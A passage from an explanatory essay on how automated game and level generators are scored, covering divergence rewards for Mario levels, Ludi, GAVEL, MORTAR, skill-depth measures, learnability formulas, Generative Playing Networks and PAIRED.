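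Tile patterns did poorly in this comparison, and larger patterns did worse. Counting each kind of tile, regardless of position, worked better. The best formulas came from neural networks that compare images. When Berns and colleagues instead checked how often each formula agreed with individual people, 2 by 2 patterns did fairly well on *Zelda*.

The study didn't include Mario, so these results may not apply to it. Berns and colleagues also deliberately chose very different levels, so few of the larger patterns occurred in more than one level, while neighbouring Mario segments have much more in common. People's agreement with one another was only low to moderate, which limits how well any formula could match their judgments. Still, a KL divergence of 0.5 may not feel more novel to players than one of 0.3.

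A level's looks can also differ from how it plays, and the participants saw only still images. Widening a pit by one tile hardly changes the frequencies, but it can turn an easy jump into an impossible one. New decorations in the sky could raise the divergence without affecting play. Koster similarly distinguishes a problem, such as learning to multiply, from its content, such as 6 × 9. Players need varied instances of a problem to learn from, but counting tiles doesn't show whether a new arrangement teaches them anything. A more literal version of the theory would reward the player's learning itself, as Cheng's proxy does.

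### Adding the player's path

*The Fun Facets of Mario* (Wang, Liu and Yannakakis, 2022) kept the idea of moderate change but measured it in two ways. For tile patterns, it replaced KL divergence with *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each segment's frequencies with the average of the two segments. Any pattern that occurs in either segment has an average above zero, so the calculation needs no added constant. The result is also the same whichever segment comes first.

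Their other measure, gameplay divergence, compares how a test player moves through two segments. The program records the player's position in every frame, then matches the two paths using *dynamic time warping*, which lets one point on a path match several points on the other. If the paths were compared frame by frame, a pause before a jump in one segment would put every later position out of step and exaggerate the difference. Dynamic time warping finds the matching with the smallest total distance, and gameplay divergence is that total divided by the width of a segment.

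Wang and colleagues also replaced the flat band with a target, $g$. A segment with divergence $D$ from an earlier one gets

$$\min\left\{r,\;1-\frac{|D-g|}{g}\right\},$$

where $r$ is a cap on the credit. They compare each new segment with the four before it, using caps of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, from the most recent to the oldest. They then add up the four credits and divide by 2, the sum of the caps, so that a perfect segment scores 1.

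For tile patterns, the target divergence is 0.1. A new segment gets full credit against its immediate predecessor if the divergence is between 0.08 and 0.12, and against the segment four places back if it is between 0.02 and 0.18. The wider range represents a player's fading memory. An exact copy gets 0, a divergence of 0.3 gets −1, and greater divergences get even less, so this reward penalizes excessive change more severely than repetition.

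The targets again came from existing levels. Wang and colleagues compared 1,000 random levels with 729 overlapping pieces of Nintendo's levels, assuming that good measures of fun should score the human designs highly. Most of Nintendo's pieces scored high on both measures, while the random levels' scores were scattered. But they had used both sets to choose the targets, so this isn't an independent test. They acknowledge that treating human-designed levels as the standard of fun is a strong assumption, since not every player enjoys every level.

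They trained three designer agents and also penalized each one for unplayable segments. The scores below are averages over 100 levels of 25 segments each.

| Rewarded for | Tile-pattern score | Gameplay score |
|---|---|---|
| Gameplay change | 0.685 | 0.938 |
| Tile-pattern change | 0.974 | 0.826 |
| Both | 0.975 | 0.946 |
| Random choices, no training | 0.493 | 0.536 |

The agent rewarded only for gameplay made levels that looked monotonous, even though the test player's paths through them varied. Rewarding changes in both appearance and gameplay fixed this without lowering either score. About 17% of the random segments were unplayable, compared with under 1% of those made by each trained agent.

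### Fewer enemies for the player who hunts them

Gameplay divergence depends on the player, which brings the reward closer to Koster's theory. Wang and colleagues used three test players based on A\*. The *runner* tries to finish quickly, the *killer* goes after enemies and the *collector* goes after coins.

A generator trained with one test player could make levels that another often failed. When the generator was trained with the runner, the runner failed on 0.2% of segments, but the collector failed on 47% and the killer on 68%. When it was trained with the killer, none of the three failed on more than 5% of segments. A playability rate measured with a single test player can therefore be almost meaningless for people who play in a different style.

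The generators also adapted strangely to their test players. The one trained with the killer seemed to make fewer enemies than the one trained with the runner, and the one trained with the collector made fewer coins. Wang and colleagues explain that many enemies make the killer's paths differ too much between segments, so removing enemies brings the divergence back towards its target. They take this as confirmation that the formula works as intended. But it looks doubtful as a way of pleasing players, since someone who enjoys fighting enemies would presumably want more of them.

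Simulated players may also be poor substitutes for people with the same goals. Arimura and colleagues trained their own runner, killer and collector using only rewards, then compared them with recordings of human play. In the same situations, the agents' preferred action matched the person's only about 1.5% of the time. This figure doesn't apply directly to A\* agents, because these agents didn't use A\* and people can reach the same goal by different moves. But it shows that an agent can play Mario well without playing it as people do.

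### What players reported

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) later tested the formulas with over 90 participants in *Fun as Moderate Divergence*. They found that moderate change, in both levels and gameplay, was highly consistent with what the participants considered fun. This is much better evidence than the comparison with Nintendo's levels, because it comes from players.

The generators did less well. They were meant to produce levels for particular kinds of player, but they only partly matched the preferences of some players. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that richer data, such as players' actions and the events they trigger, would show differences that a path through the level does not capture. The weaker result matters more for a designer agent, because Goodhart's law applies even to a formula that agrees with players about existing levels.

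Some of the fun people report may come from their beliefs about a level rather than the level itself. In a survey using *Super Mario Bros* and *Sokoban*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) found that players couldn't reliably tell human-designed levels from generated ones, but gave higher fun ratings to levels they believed a person had made. Two players could therefore take the same path through the same level and rate it differently, while each of Wang and colleagues' measures would give both playthroughs the same score.

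## Scoring a game's rules by simulated play

A program can compare two levels tile by tile, but it is hard to tell how a game plays from its written rules. Changing one number in a rule can produce a game that the first player always wins. Systems that design rules therefore tend to work in a loop of generating rules, having programs play them many times, and combining statistics from the playouts into a score.

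*Rules and mechanics*, by Nelson, Togelius and colleagues, traces how this approach developed. An early rule generator, METAGAME, drew chess-like games at random from a grammar of possible rules and did not measure their quality. A later system had programs play small chess variants against each other and rejected any variant in which one side won too often. Balance was its main test, although a balanced game can still be dull.

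### Ludi and its 57 measurements

*Evolutionary game design* (2010), a paper on Cameron Browne's system *Ludi*, starts from the observation that it is easy to create new board games but hard to predict which ones will interest people.

Ludi stores each game as a tree of rule parts. Noughts and crosses, for example, consists of two players, a 3 by 3 board and a win for three in a row. To make a new game, Ludi swaps parts between two existing games and sometimes changes a part at random. *Cameron Browne's "Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games"* (Nathan, 2018) gives the example of a change that turns three in a row from a win into a loss.

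Programs then play the new game against each other, and Ludi computes three kinds of measurements. *Intrinsic* measurements, such as whether players win by making a line, come from the rules alone. *Playability* measurements, such as how many playouts end in a draw, come from the results. *Quality* measurements come from the course of play, using Ludi's estimate at every turn of how far the eventual winner was ahead or behind. Suppose the winner's lead over six turns was 0.1, −0.3, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and 1. The winner trailed for three turns and then recovered, which Ludi counts as *drama*. A lead that rose steadily from 0.1 to 1 would have no drama. A program that misjudges positions may record a comeback by a player who was never behind.

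To find out which of the 57 measurements mattered to people, Browne asked volunteers to play pairs of games from a set of 79 existing ones and say which of each pair they preferred. Programs played the same games to supply the measurements. According to Nathan, Browne selected the 17 measurements that best matched people's preferences. They included the length of the game, how uncertain the result was late in play, and "killer moves". They also included a measure of how well a game lends itself to puzzles, but Browne dropped it because it took too long to compute. Some of the 17 described the winning condition, though Nelson and colleagues, who include Browne, write that no intrinsic measurement proved useful.

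Choosing the best 17 of 57 measurements probably overstates how well they predict preference, so the new games were a fairer test. Even if none of the 57 were related to preference, about three would pass the usual 1-in-20 significance test by chance.

Ludi evolved 1,389 games in a week. A filter then removed games that usually ended in a draw, favoured one side, gave a serious advantage to whoever moved first or second, or were too short or too long. Browne's later account, also titled *Evolutionary Game Design*, puts the share removed at about 98%. Some of the original volunteers compared the remaining 19 games in pairs. They ranked Ndengrod first, as Ludi had. They ranked Yavalath second, while Ludi had placed it fourth, according to Browne's slides on *Evolutionary Game Design*. Browne describes the overall correlation as good.

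This is real evidence, because Browne hadn't used these games to choose the measurements. But there were only 19 games, and the volunteers came from the same group whose tastes had shaped the score.

In Yavalath, players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. The second rule lets players force each other's moves. If White threatens to complete a line of four, Black has to block, and White can arrange the threat so that the blocking piece gives Black a losing line of three.

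The Spanish publisher nestorgames released both games in 2009, with Ndengrod renamed Pentalath. By 2012, BoardGameGeek users ranked Yavalath 99th among more than 4,300 abstract board games. Curiosity may have helped its ranking, since the publisher advertised that a computer had invented the game.

Ludi also produced a game, Lammothm, that was one change away from being very good. It combined the captures of Go with the aim of connecting opposite sides of the board, but pieces also connected diagonally, which nearly ruined it. Without the diagonal connections, it would have been Gonnect, which Nelson and colleagues count among the best games of its type. A low score for Lammothm would not show a designer agent that a single edit could fix the game.

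### How GAVEL scores a game

GAVEL, the 2024 system that evolves board games, covers a much wider range of rules than Ludi. Todd and colleagues considered Ludi's specialised measurements impractical for this range, so they chose a few statistics that apply to almost any board game. GAVEL starts from 14 existing games and uses a language model to rewrite pieces of their code. It groups the resulting games into many kinds and keeps the highest-scoring game of each kind, a method known as quality-diversity search.

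Every new game goes through a series of tests, with the cheapest first:

- A game whose code doesn't compile gets −3.
- A game that compiles but can't be played, for example because its pieces have no moves, gets −2.
- Two players who move at random then play the game 100 times. If their win rates differ by more than 0.5, or if fewer than half of the positions offer more than one legal move, the game gets −1.
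- A game that passes all of these tests gets a score between 0.01 and 1.

The random playouts are fast, so GAVEL wastes little time on hopeless games. If a designer agent's reward were the change in this score after each edit, it would also earn a reward for fixing a broken game.

For the last step, GAVEL uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which tries many continuations from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have led to good results. Two MCTS players play the game ten times. GAVEL stops any playout that reaches 50 moves per player and calls it a draw. It then computes six metrics, each between 0 and 1.

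| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Balance | One minus the largest gap between two players' win rates |
| Decisiveness | Share of playouts that don't end in a draw |
| Completion | Share of playouts that reach an end |
| Agency | Share of turns on which the player has more than one legal move |
| Coverage | Share of board spaces that a piece occupies at some point |
| Strategic depth | Share of ten further games that an MCTS player wins against a random one |

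Todd and colleagues describe balance as the gap, but they presumably mean one minus the gap, since GAVEL rejects games with low balance.

The final score is the *harmonic mean* of the six metrics. For scores $x_1$ to $x_n$, this is

$$H=\frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{x_n}}.$$

If a game scores 0.9 on four measures and 0.1 on a fifth, the arithmetic mean is 0.74, but the harmonic mean is only 5 ÷ (4/0.9 + 1/0.1), or about 0.35. Raising the lowest score from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the harmonic mean to 0.53, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 barely changes it. A designer agent rewarded by the harmonic mean therefore raises its reward most by repairing the game's worst fault.

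For example, two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, so the game's decisiveness is 0, but it does well on the other five metrics. Its arithmetic mean would be about 0.8, but its harmonic mean would be about 0.06, even though GAVEL raises any metric below 0.01 to 0.01 so that one failure doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

Ten playouts give a noisy score. Even in a fair game without draws, the two win rates will differ by about 0.25 on average, so the game's balance score will average only about 0.75. A search that keeps the highest-scoring games will also keep some that scored well by chance.

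The limit of 50 moves causes a more systematic error. A game of Go on a full-size board usually takes more than 100 moves in total, so GAVEL would stop nearly every playout and call it a draw. Decisiveness, completion and depth would all fall to their minimums, and Go would score about 0.02. Todd and colleagues acknowledge that the limit excludes many potentially interesting games, but they needed it to keep the computing time manageable.

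### What GAVEL produced

Todd and colleagues ran GAVEL three times, generating about 4,500 variants per run. On average, the final collection contained about 118 kinds of game that passed the basic tests, and in about 107 of those kinds the best game scored above 0.5. When the language model GPT-4o modified the same starting games without evolutionary search, the figures were about 85 and 81. The search therefore found more kinds of high-scoring game. But in both collections, over 90% of the games that passed the basic tests also scored above 0.5, so that threshold barely separates good games from adequate ones.

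Experts who knew the existing games then played some of the high-scoring games. YavaGo stood out. It is a descendant of Yavalath in which five in a row wins, four in a row loses and players capture pieces by surrounding them. It happens to combine the main idea of Yavalath with the captures of Ndengrod, Ludi's other success. A variant of the connection game Havannah that forbids players to place a piece next to the previous move also stood out.

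These tests show that GAVEL can find games that interest experts. But Todd and colleagues don't report how many high-scoring games the experts disliked, and they left a larger player study for future work. So we can't tell whether a game that scores 0.9 is usually better than one that scores 0.6.

The playtests also showed that some games included useless equipment, such as dice that nobody ever rolled. The score can't detect this fault because an unused rule doesn't change any playout, but a person still has to read the rule and wonder what it is for.

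### The gap between strong and weak players

GAVEL's last metric is a simple estimate of *skill depth*. Depth is hard to define, but game designers widely regard it as desirable, according to *Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents* (Liu, Togelius and colleagues, 2017). One way to estimate it is to compare how players of different strengths do at the same game. A larger gap between their results is supposed to mean a deeper game.

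The depth score depends heavily on the choice of weak player. GAVEL uses one that moves at random. A competent player beats a random one in most games of noughts and crosses, so a game with very little to learn can score high for depth.

*Measuring Games* (Browne, 2022) proposed a more demanding test that pairs an MCTS player with a copy that searches twice as much. In a game with four legal moves, the weaker player might try 8 continuations before each move and the stronger one 16. Later matches use 16 against 32, 32 against 64, and so on. If the stronger player keeps winning after many doublings, the game rewards deep thinking. In a simple game, both players soon find the best moves and the stronger one loses its advantage.

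Browne fits a line to the win rates and predicts the result of the next doubling. The score also takes the slope of the line into account, because otherwise a simple game in which thinking helps only at first could score the same as a game of pure chance. Browne tested the method on a game in which players fill a board and then roll a die to decide the winner, and it correctly measured no depth.

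The calculation took about 20 seconds for most games, but four hours for chess and twelve for full-size Go. Browne reports "some correlation" between the scores and BoardGameGeek ratings. The method could separate games with no strategy from games with some, and it detected signs of deeper strategy. But the result depends on how long the programs search. It also shows only that strategies could exist, not that people could find them.

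A gap in results can also come from a weakness specific to one opponent. Liu and colleagues adjusted the settings of a two-player space battle, including the speed of the ships and the penalty for firing a missile (0 to 100 points), which gave 14,400 possible versions. Each hit earned 100 points, and the player with more points after 500 time steps won. They scored each version by how often an MCTS player beat a scripted opponent that only rotated and shot.

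Missile cost affected this win rate more than any other setting. Liu and colleagues explain that this is because the scripted opponent fires constantly, while the MCTS player fires only when it needs to. At a cost of 100 points, even a missile that hits only breaks even, so the scripted player can never finish above zero. A player who never fires finishes on zero and wins if even one of the scripted player's missiles misses. Liu and colleagues note that a person could probably win by avoiding missiles and never shooting. Such a version can produce a huge gap between the two players without having any depth.

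### Valuing one mechanic at a time

Using several players makes the evaluation less dependent on any one opponent. *MORTAR* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates small video games with five players: three MCTS players that search for 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 iterations, one that moves at random, and one that does nothing. If a game rewards skill, they should finish in that order.

MORTAR measures the agreement between the expected order and the actual one with a statistic called *Kendall's tau*. Five players form ten pairs. If $C$ pairs finish in the expected order and $D$ pairs finish the wrong way round, then

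$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{10}.$$

Tau is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a complete reversal. In *AllyCraft*, a generated game about commanding allies, only the random player and the idle one were in the wrong order, apparently because the game deducts points for some actions. Nine of the ten pairs were right, so tau was 0.8.

Tau ignores the size of the gaps between win rates. Five players with win rates of 52%, 51%, 50%, 49% and 48% get the same perfect score as five with rates of 95%, 70%, 50%, 20% and 5%. Tau therefore measures whether skill decides the order, but it is a poor measure of how much skill matters.

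MORTAR mainly evolves *mechanics* rather than whole games. Mechanics are rules for what players and objects can do, such as summoning an ally or breaking a wall. A language model writes each mechanic as a piece of code. Since a mechanic has no value outside a game, MORTAR builds games around it by adding other mechanics one at a time, and computes tau for each game. It then has to determine how much each mechanic contributed to a game's tau.

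For this, Nasir and colleagues adapted the *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for dividing credit among team members. It averages how much each member improves the result when they join, across every order in which the members could join. Suppose MORTAR is testing a mechanic for pushing blocks. A game with pushing alone has a tau of 0.2, and adding allies raises it to 0.8. If pushing joins first, it contributes 0.2 and allies contribute 0.6.

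The other order, in which allies join first, requires the tau of a game with allies alone. MORTAR never builds that game because every game in this test includes pushing, and MORTAR counts untested combinations as 0. Allies therefore contribute 0 in this order, and pushing contributes 0.8. Averaged over both orders, pushing contributes 0.5 and allies contribute 0.3.

This shortcut can credit the wrong mechanic. If a game with only allies also had a tau of 0.8, adding pushing would not change it, and the full Shapley values would be 0.1 for pushing and 0.7 for allies. The shortcut saves a lot of computing, because each extra mechanic doubles the number of combinations, but it favours whichever mechanic is under test.

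MORTAR uses tree search to combine mechanics, and Nasir and colleagues compared this search with simpler methods. Mechanics from the full system had an average contribution of 0.20, against 0.06 when the system combined them at random. However, this comparison uses the same score that MORTAR optimizes. Only about 17% of the games MORTAR built worked at all.

To see whether tau matched people's preferences, Nasir and colleagues asked ten people to play six of the games in three pairs. For each pair, participants chose which game was more interesting, novel, frustrating and fun, and which was easier to understand. They could also answer "both" or "neither". The total below is the number of votes for the four good qualities minus the number for frustration.

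| Pair | Tau | Votes for "fun to play" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HuntBreakout* / *TreasureHunt* | 0.5 / 0.4 | 7 / 1 | 22 / 3 |
| *AllyCraft* / *CrystalCavernsCommander* | 0.8 / 0.3 | 6 / 3 | 17 / 6 |
| *MagneticProwess* / *HeroHunt* | 0.6 / 0.3 | 4 / 5 | 10 / 16 |

People preferred the game with the higher tau in two of the three pairs. Nasir and colleagues see a general correlation, but random guessing would match people's preferences in at least two of three pairs half the time. The pair with the smallest difference in tau also had by far the largest difference in votes, perhaps because *HuntBreakout* let players break through walls and *TreasureHunt* didn't.

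### How the choice of player changes the rules

*Mechanic Maker 2.0* (Jara Gonzalez, Cooper and Guzdial, 2023) tested whether different simulated players would favour different rules. It used a small platform level with a T-shaped obstacle between the player and the goal. The player can't get past the obstacle by walking and jumping, so the system has to invent an extra rule that the player may trigger. One such rule adds 9 to the player's height whenever it is below 8.

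One version of the system tested each rule with A\*, which is given the rule's effects and plans the shortest route to the goal. The other used a reinforcement learning agent, which started with no information about the rule and trained for 2,000 attempts. Jara Gonzalez and colleagues argue that the second is closer to a person, who also has to learn a new rule by trial and error.

Each version ran until it stopped producing new rules. A\* led to 12 different rules and the learning player to 20, and the two sets changed different things.

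| What the rule changes | Rules found with A\* | Rules found with the learning player |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the player | 74% | 35% |
| Force of a jump | 26% | 15% |
| Speed | 0% | 45% |
| Horizontal position | 0% | 5% |

The most common type of rule found with the learning player never appeared with A\*. One of these rules made the player so fast that it passed through the obstacle. That counts as success in the simulation, but a person might take it for a bug.

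The learning player also got around part of the score. Jara Gonzalez and colleagues wanted to avoid rules that just carry the player to the goal, so they designed the score to favour rules that the player used about as often as its ordinary moves. The learning player sometimes wandered away from the goal before using a rule that carried it there, which evened out the counts. The player was not trained on the score, but its own reward included a bonus for every movement, which may explain the wandering.

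Some of the difference between the two sets of rules may come from the scores, which were not quite the same in the two versions. One counted how often the player left the level, while the other included the player's distance from the goal. The published formula is also puzzling, because balanced use of a rule raises the score, but the search selects for low scores. No people tried the rules, so the experiment shows that the choice of player matters but not which player is the better guide.

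A player's aims matter as well as its abilities. *CogniPlay* (2025) points out that people play for many reasons besides winning, and proposes a more human-like player for Ludii, the software that runs GAVEL's games. Ludii currently relies on MCTS and a related method that learns from search. A more human-like player might, for instance, attack when defending would be safer, because attacking is more fun. Statistics from players that only try to win would not show how the game goes for such a player.

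Even if simulated players played like real people, the results of their games could be a poor guide to how people experience a game. *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games* describes a system that designed fighting games with different but evenly matched characters. In a preliminary study, the games met the system's formal target in human play as well as in simulation, but people's experience was not what the researchers had expected.

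### Theme, clarity and feel

Playouts leave out anything that doesn't affect a program's moves, most clearly theme. Before training its language model, GAVEL replaces the names of games and pieces with neutral labels, so a game about rival gardeners would get the same score as one about rival armies with the same rules. But people care about theme and presentation. Nathan, a board game reviewer, describes narrowing down a list of new releases partly by theme and components. Participants in MORTAR's study repeatedly mentioned the lack of animation and limited graphics.

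In an essay on abstract games, J. Mark Thompson argues that a good game needs clarity as well as depth. He means that an ordinary person can form a judgment about the best move without devoting a career to the game. Without clarity, players have no instincts to guide them. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) doesn't need instincts because it can try thousands of continuations before every move. A program may therefore play a game better by searching more, even if people can only guess which moves are good.

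Nelson and colleagues consider Ndengrod the better and deeper of Ludi's two published games, but they expect it to remain less popular than Yavalath because its rules are harder for beginners. *AllyCraft* had the highest tau of the six games in MORTAR's study, yet only three of the ten participants chose it as the easier of its pair to understand, and four chose neither. One of Ludi's 17 selected measurements concerned clarity, but GAVEL and MORTAR have no equivalent.

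How a mechanic feels to use is even harder to measure. Nelson and colleagues discuss *Angelina*, an earlier system that tested new mechanics by checking whether they made it possible to finish an otherwise impossible level. A button that teleports the player to the exit would pass this test and make the rest of the game pointless. The endlessly reusable parachute in the action game *Just Cause 2* is also useful, but its designers clearly meant it to be enjoyable to handle as well. A program that only checks whether it can reach the exit cannot distinguish these two mechanics.

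### Statistics as a filter

The people who build these systems mostly agree with such criticisms. Todd and colleagues call their metrics "minimal" and say that a high score is far from enough to show that a game is interesting. Browne says that quick tests of fairness, decisiveness and length can remove badly flawed rules but give little insight into quality.

For that purpose, the statistics work well. Browne's example is Mū Tōrere, a traditional Māori game in which players move pieces to an adjacent empty point and lose if they can't move. Browne compared four versions that differ only in when a piece must start next to an enemy piece. Three failed, one because of its length, one because it was unfair and one because it rarely produced a winner. Browne could reject these versions without asking players whether they enjoyed them. Ludi's filter did the same on a larger scale when it cut 1,389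 games to 19, few enough for volunteers to play.

A filter can still reject good games, as GAVEL's limit on moves would reject Go. But a dull game that passes the filter does little harm as long as people judge the games that remain.

A designer agent rewarded with the same statistics would get no reward for theme, clarity or feel, and it would keep raising the statistics even where players would never notice. Thresholds like PCGRL's would remove the reward for those gains, but the agent would then need another reward for making one working game better than another. Ludi used its volunteers' choices to judge which games were better, while GAVEL left that judgment to the experts who played its games.

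## Rewarding the right difficulty for a player that is learning

The simulated players that GAVEL and MORTAR use to score games don't improve from one playout to the next. People improve as they play, and according to Koster's theory that improvement is much of the fun. So a designer agent could instead be rewarded for how much a learning player improves, or for an easier-to-compute sign that the game is neither too hard nor too easy to learn from.

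### Fun as the speed of learning

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word *flow* for complete absorption in an activity. It tends to occur when the challenge roughly matches a person's skill. People become anxious when the challenge is far above their skill and bored when it is far below. Since practice raises skill, a game that keeps someone in flow has to get harder as the player improves. But the concept doesn't include a formula, so a designer agent would still need a way to measure challenge and skill on the same scale.

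Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, did offer a formula. The idea is that data is interesting while an observer is learning to *compress* it, which means finding regularities that let the observer store it in fewer bits. Let $h$ be everything the observer has seen so far, and let $C_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $C_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the number of bits needed to store it before and after some learning. The reward is

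$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h).$$

Suppose an enemy in an arcade game keeps moving left, left, right. A player who sees no pattern has to store 300 moves at one bit each. Once the player spots the pattern, they can store a short rule instead. If the rule takes 10 bits, the reward is the 290 bits saved. The next 300 moves bring almost no reward, because the player can already predict them. If the enemy moved at random, the player would still need about 300 bits for 300 moves, however long they watched, and the reward would stay near zero.

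Schmidhuber's examples are a dark room, which is completely predictable, and a screen of white noise, which is completely unpredictable. Both are boring because neither allows any progress. The formula uses the same history for both measurements because otherwise an observer could earn a reward by walking away from the screen into the dark room, where there is less to store.

Schmidhuber gives the example of learning to juggle three balls, first for one second, then two, then four, and grinning at each improvement. In *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (2010), he states that this learning progress is the fun.

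Unlike the reward for Mario levels, this theory has no fixed ideal mixture of the familiar and the new. Fun depends on the player, as in Koster's theory, just as a song can sound like noise to one listener and be too familiar to another. A designer agent that maximised this reward would have to keep changing its games, because each game stops earning reward once the player has mastered it.

### Training a program on every game

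Togelius and Schmidhuber tried this in *An Experiment in Automatic Game Design* (2008), a proof of concept that evolved the rules of simple arcade games in which coloured objects move and collide on a small grid. Each game's fitness, the score that decides whether evolution keeps it, was its *learnability*. A learning algorithm practised each game during evaluation, so the search could favour games that a program could get better at.

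*Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing* (Bontrager and Togelius, 2020) describes the experiment as including a learning algorithm. Jara Gonzalez and colleagues instead list it among systems that score rules by fixed heuristics without simulating play. The first account is more likely to be right, since Togelius also worked on the paper that reported the experiment.

Bontrager and Togelius also say that the procedure requires a great deal of computation. The learning player that Jara Gonzalez and colleagues used to test new rules took 5 to 15 minutes to train on each one. At 10 minutes per game, a search that tried 100 games per generation would take about 17 hours per generation. A designer agent that trained for 100 million steps, as in PCGRL, would take about 1,900 years if it had to wait 10 minutes after every step.

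One advantage a program has over a human playtester is that researchers can erase everything it has learned, so they can test every new rule on a true beginner.

### Difficulty from the success rate

A method that takes less compute skips the training and estimates how much there is left to learn from the player's current results. If the player wins a share $p$ of its attempts, the reward is $p(1-p)$.

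In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) take this formula from earlier work and also call the result learnability, though it predicts improvement rather than measuring it. They interpret $p$ as the chance of a success the player can learn from, and $1-p$ as the room left for improvement. A level the player wins 10% of the time scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The score reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50% and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. Levels the player always wins or always loses score zero.

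The same formula gives the variance of a result that counts 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it measures how inconsistent the results are. Luck also makes results inconsistent. If a coin toss decides the game, every player wins half the time, so the game scores the maximum of 0.25 even though nobody can get better at it. Training a player on the coin toss would reveal the problem, because $p$ would stay at 0.5.

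Rutherford and colleagues restrict the score to games without chance that end in success or failure. If a player sometimes wins and sometimes loses a level of such a game, the difference must come from the player's choices, so a win shows that better choices exist. But the player may still learn only something trivial. If a treasure lies behind one of two identical doors, a player who guesses will win half the time, and the only thing to learn is which door it was.

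The score also needs enough attempts. A player who wins 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of losing ten attempts in a row, so a very hard level will usually get the same score as an impossible one.

### Why rewarding failure leads to impossible levels

A simpler reward for difficulty would be the player's failure rate, $1-p$, but making the game impossible to win would maximize it.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues tested a designer agent whose reward was the negative of the player's score. It placed the player, the goal and the walls in each maze, and it produced mazes with unreachable goals. A player trained on these mazes never learned to solve longer mazes than a player trained on random ones. If the player loses whatever it does, it can't learn from its results which moves are better.

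The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot, where the designer agent applied forces to the robot's joints. Dennis and colleagues limited the strength of these forces for the first 300 rounds of training. When they removed the limit, the designer agent drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed.

### Generative Playing Networks

Bontrager and Togelius avoid impossible levels by aiming for ones that the player has an even chance of winning. Their system, *Generative Playing Networks*, trains one neural network to play levels and another to generate them. The player receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it wins a fraction $p$ of the time, its average result is $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$, which is zero when $p$ is 0.5.

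The generator tries to make the square of this average as small as possible for each level. Since

$$(2p-1)^2 = 1-4p(1-p),$$

this amounts to maximising $p(1-p)$. Squaring the result level by level also closes a loophole. If half the levels were trivial and half were impossible, the player's overall average would be zero, but every single level would get the worst possible score.

Part of the player network, called the *critic*, predicts a level's result from the opening position, so the system doesn't need to estimate $p$ by playing each level many times. Because the critic and the generator are both neural networks, the training algorithm can calculate how to adjust the generator to bring the prediction closer to zero.

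This only works if the critic doesn't discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a guaranteed win 500 steps away would be worth about 0.007 at the start, so a long, easy level would look almost perfectly balanced. Bontrager and Togelius therefore set γ to 1.

They tested the system on *Zelda* dungeons of 12 by 16 tiles. After 50 million frames of play, all the levels they sampled were winnable, even when the generator had never seen a human-made level. But the levels were very simple by human standards. Most were open rooms, and only three contained enemies. The generator had started with complicated levels that nobody could solve, then made easier and easier ones.

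The player's average result settled near zero, so the generator was achieving its target. But the player never became good at unfamiliar levels, and a level that a weak player wins half the time can be trivial for a person. Bontrager and Togelius had expected the levels to progress from simplistic to interesting to far too hard as the player improved, so that someone could stop the training at the interesting stage. The player in this experiment never improved enough for that progression to happen.

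Early in training, the critic correctly predicted a value of −1 for levels that the game couldn't load. As these levels became rarer, the values it predicted for them rose, probably because the network was forgetting them. A generator that relies on the critic could then start making broken levels again without being penalised.

### A designer agent with a difficulty setting

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (2021), Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues at Electronic Arts trained a designer agent with an extra input, a number between −1 and 1, to control the difficulty. At −1, the agent gains reward when the player fails, and at 1 it loses reward. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but this version fits the results.) At every setting, the agent also earns reward when the player gets closer to the goal.

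That second reward discourages impossible levels. The designer agent builds a track one segment at a time as the player advances. If the first jump is impossible, the attempt ends before the agent has earned much for the player's progress. At −1, the agent does best by letting the player advance and then making it fall.

The method also depends on the player continuing to learn. When Gisslén and colleagues froze the player's network, the designer agent built impossible gaps, and the player kept jumping into them. A player that was still learning stopped attempting those jumps, so the designer agent had to offer jumps that were hard but possible.

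These were the results in a game about jumping between platforms:

| Difficulty setting | Player's success rate | Average distance between platforms | Average platform size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97% | 6.73 m | 5.95 m |
| 0 | 88% | 7.15 m | 5.42 m |
| −1 (hardest) | 69% | 7.46 m | 4.01 m |

The setting works even at 0, a value never used in training. But the designer agent mostly made levels harder in one way. Platforms could be between 4 and 6 metres across, and the two extreme settings used almost exactly the largest and smallest sizes. Gisslén and colleagues call this difficulty "one-dimensional" and note that players won't all find it equally challenging. To get a different kind of difficulty, they had to specify it themselves. In a racing game, they added a reward for the time the car spent in the air, which produced hillier tracks.

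### PAIRED and the gap between two players

PAIRED, the main method in the paper by Dennis and colleagues, uses a second player agent to show that a level is possible. The player in training is the *protagonist*, and the second player is the *antagonist*. Both play the same level, and the designer agent's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}).$$

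In decision theory, *regret* is the difference between the best result someone could have achieved and the result they got. The best possible player is rarely available, so the antagonist's result is used in place of the best one. The antagonist trains to widen the gap between its result and the protagonist's, while the protagonist trains to close it.

The table compares this reward with the two simpler ones, using made-up success rates and counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

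| Level | Protagonist wins | Antagonist wins | Failure, 1 − p | p(1 − p) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard maze | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| Moderate maze | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
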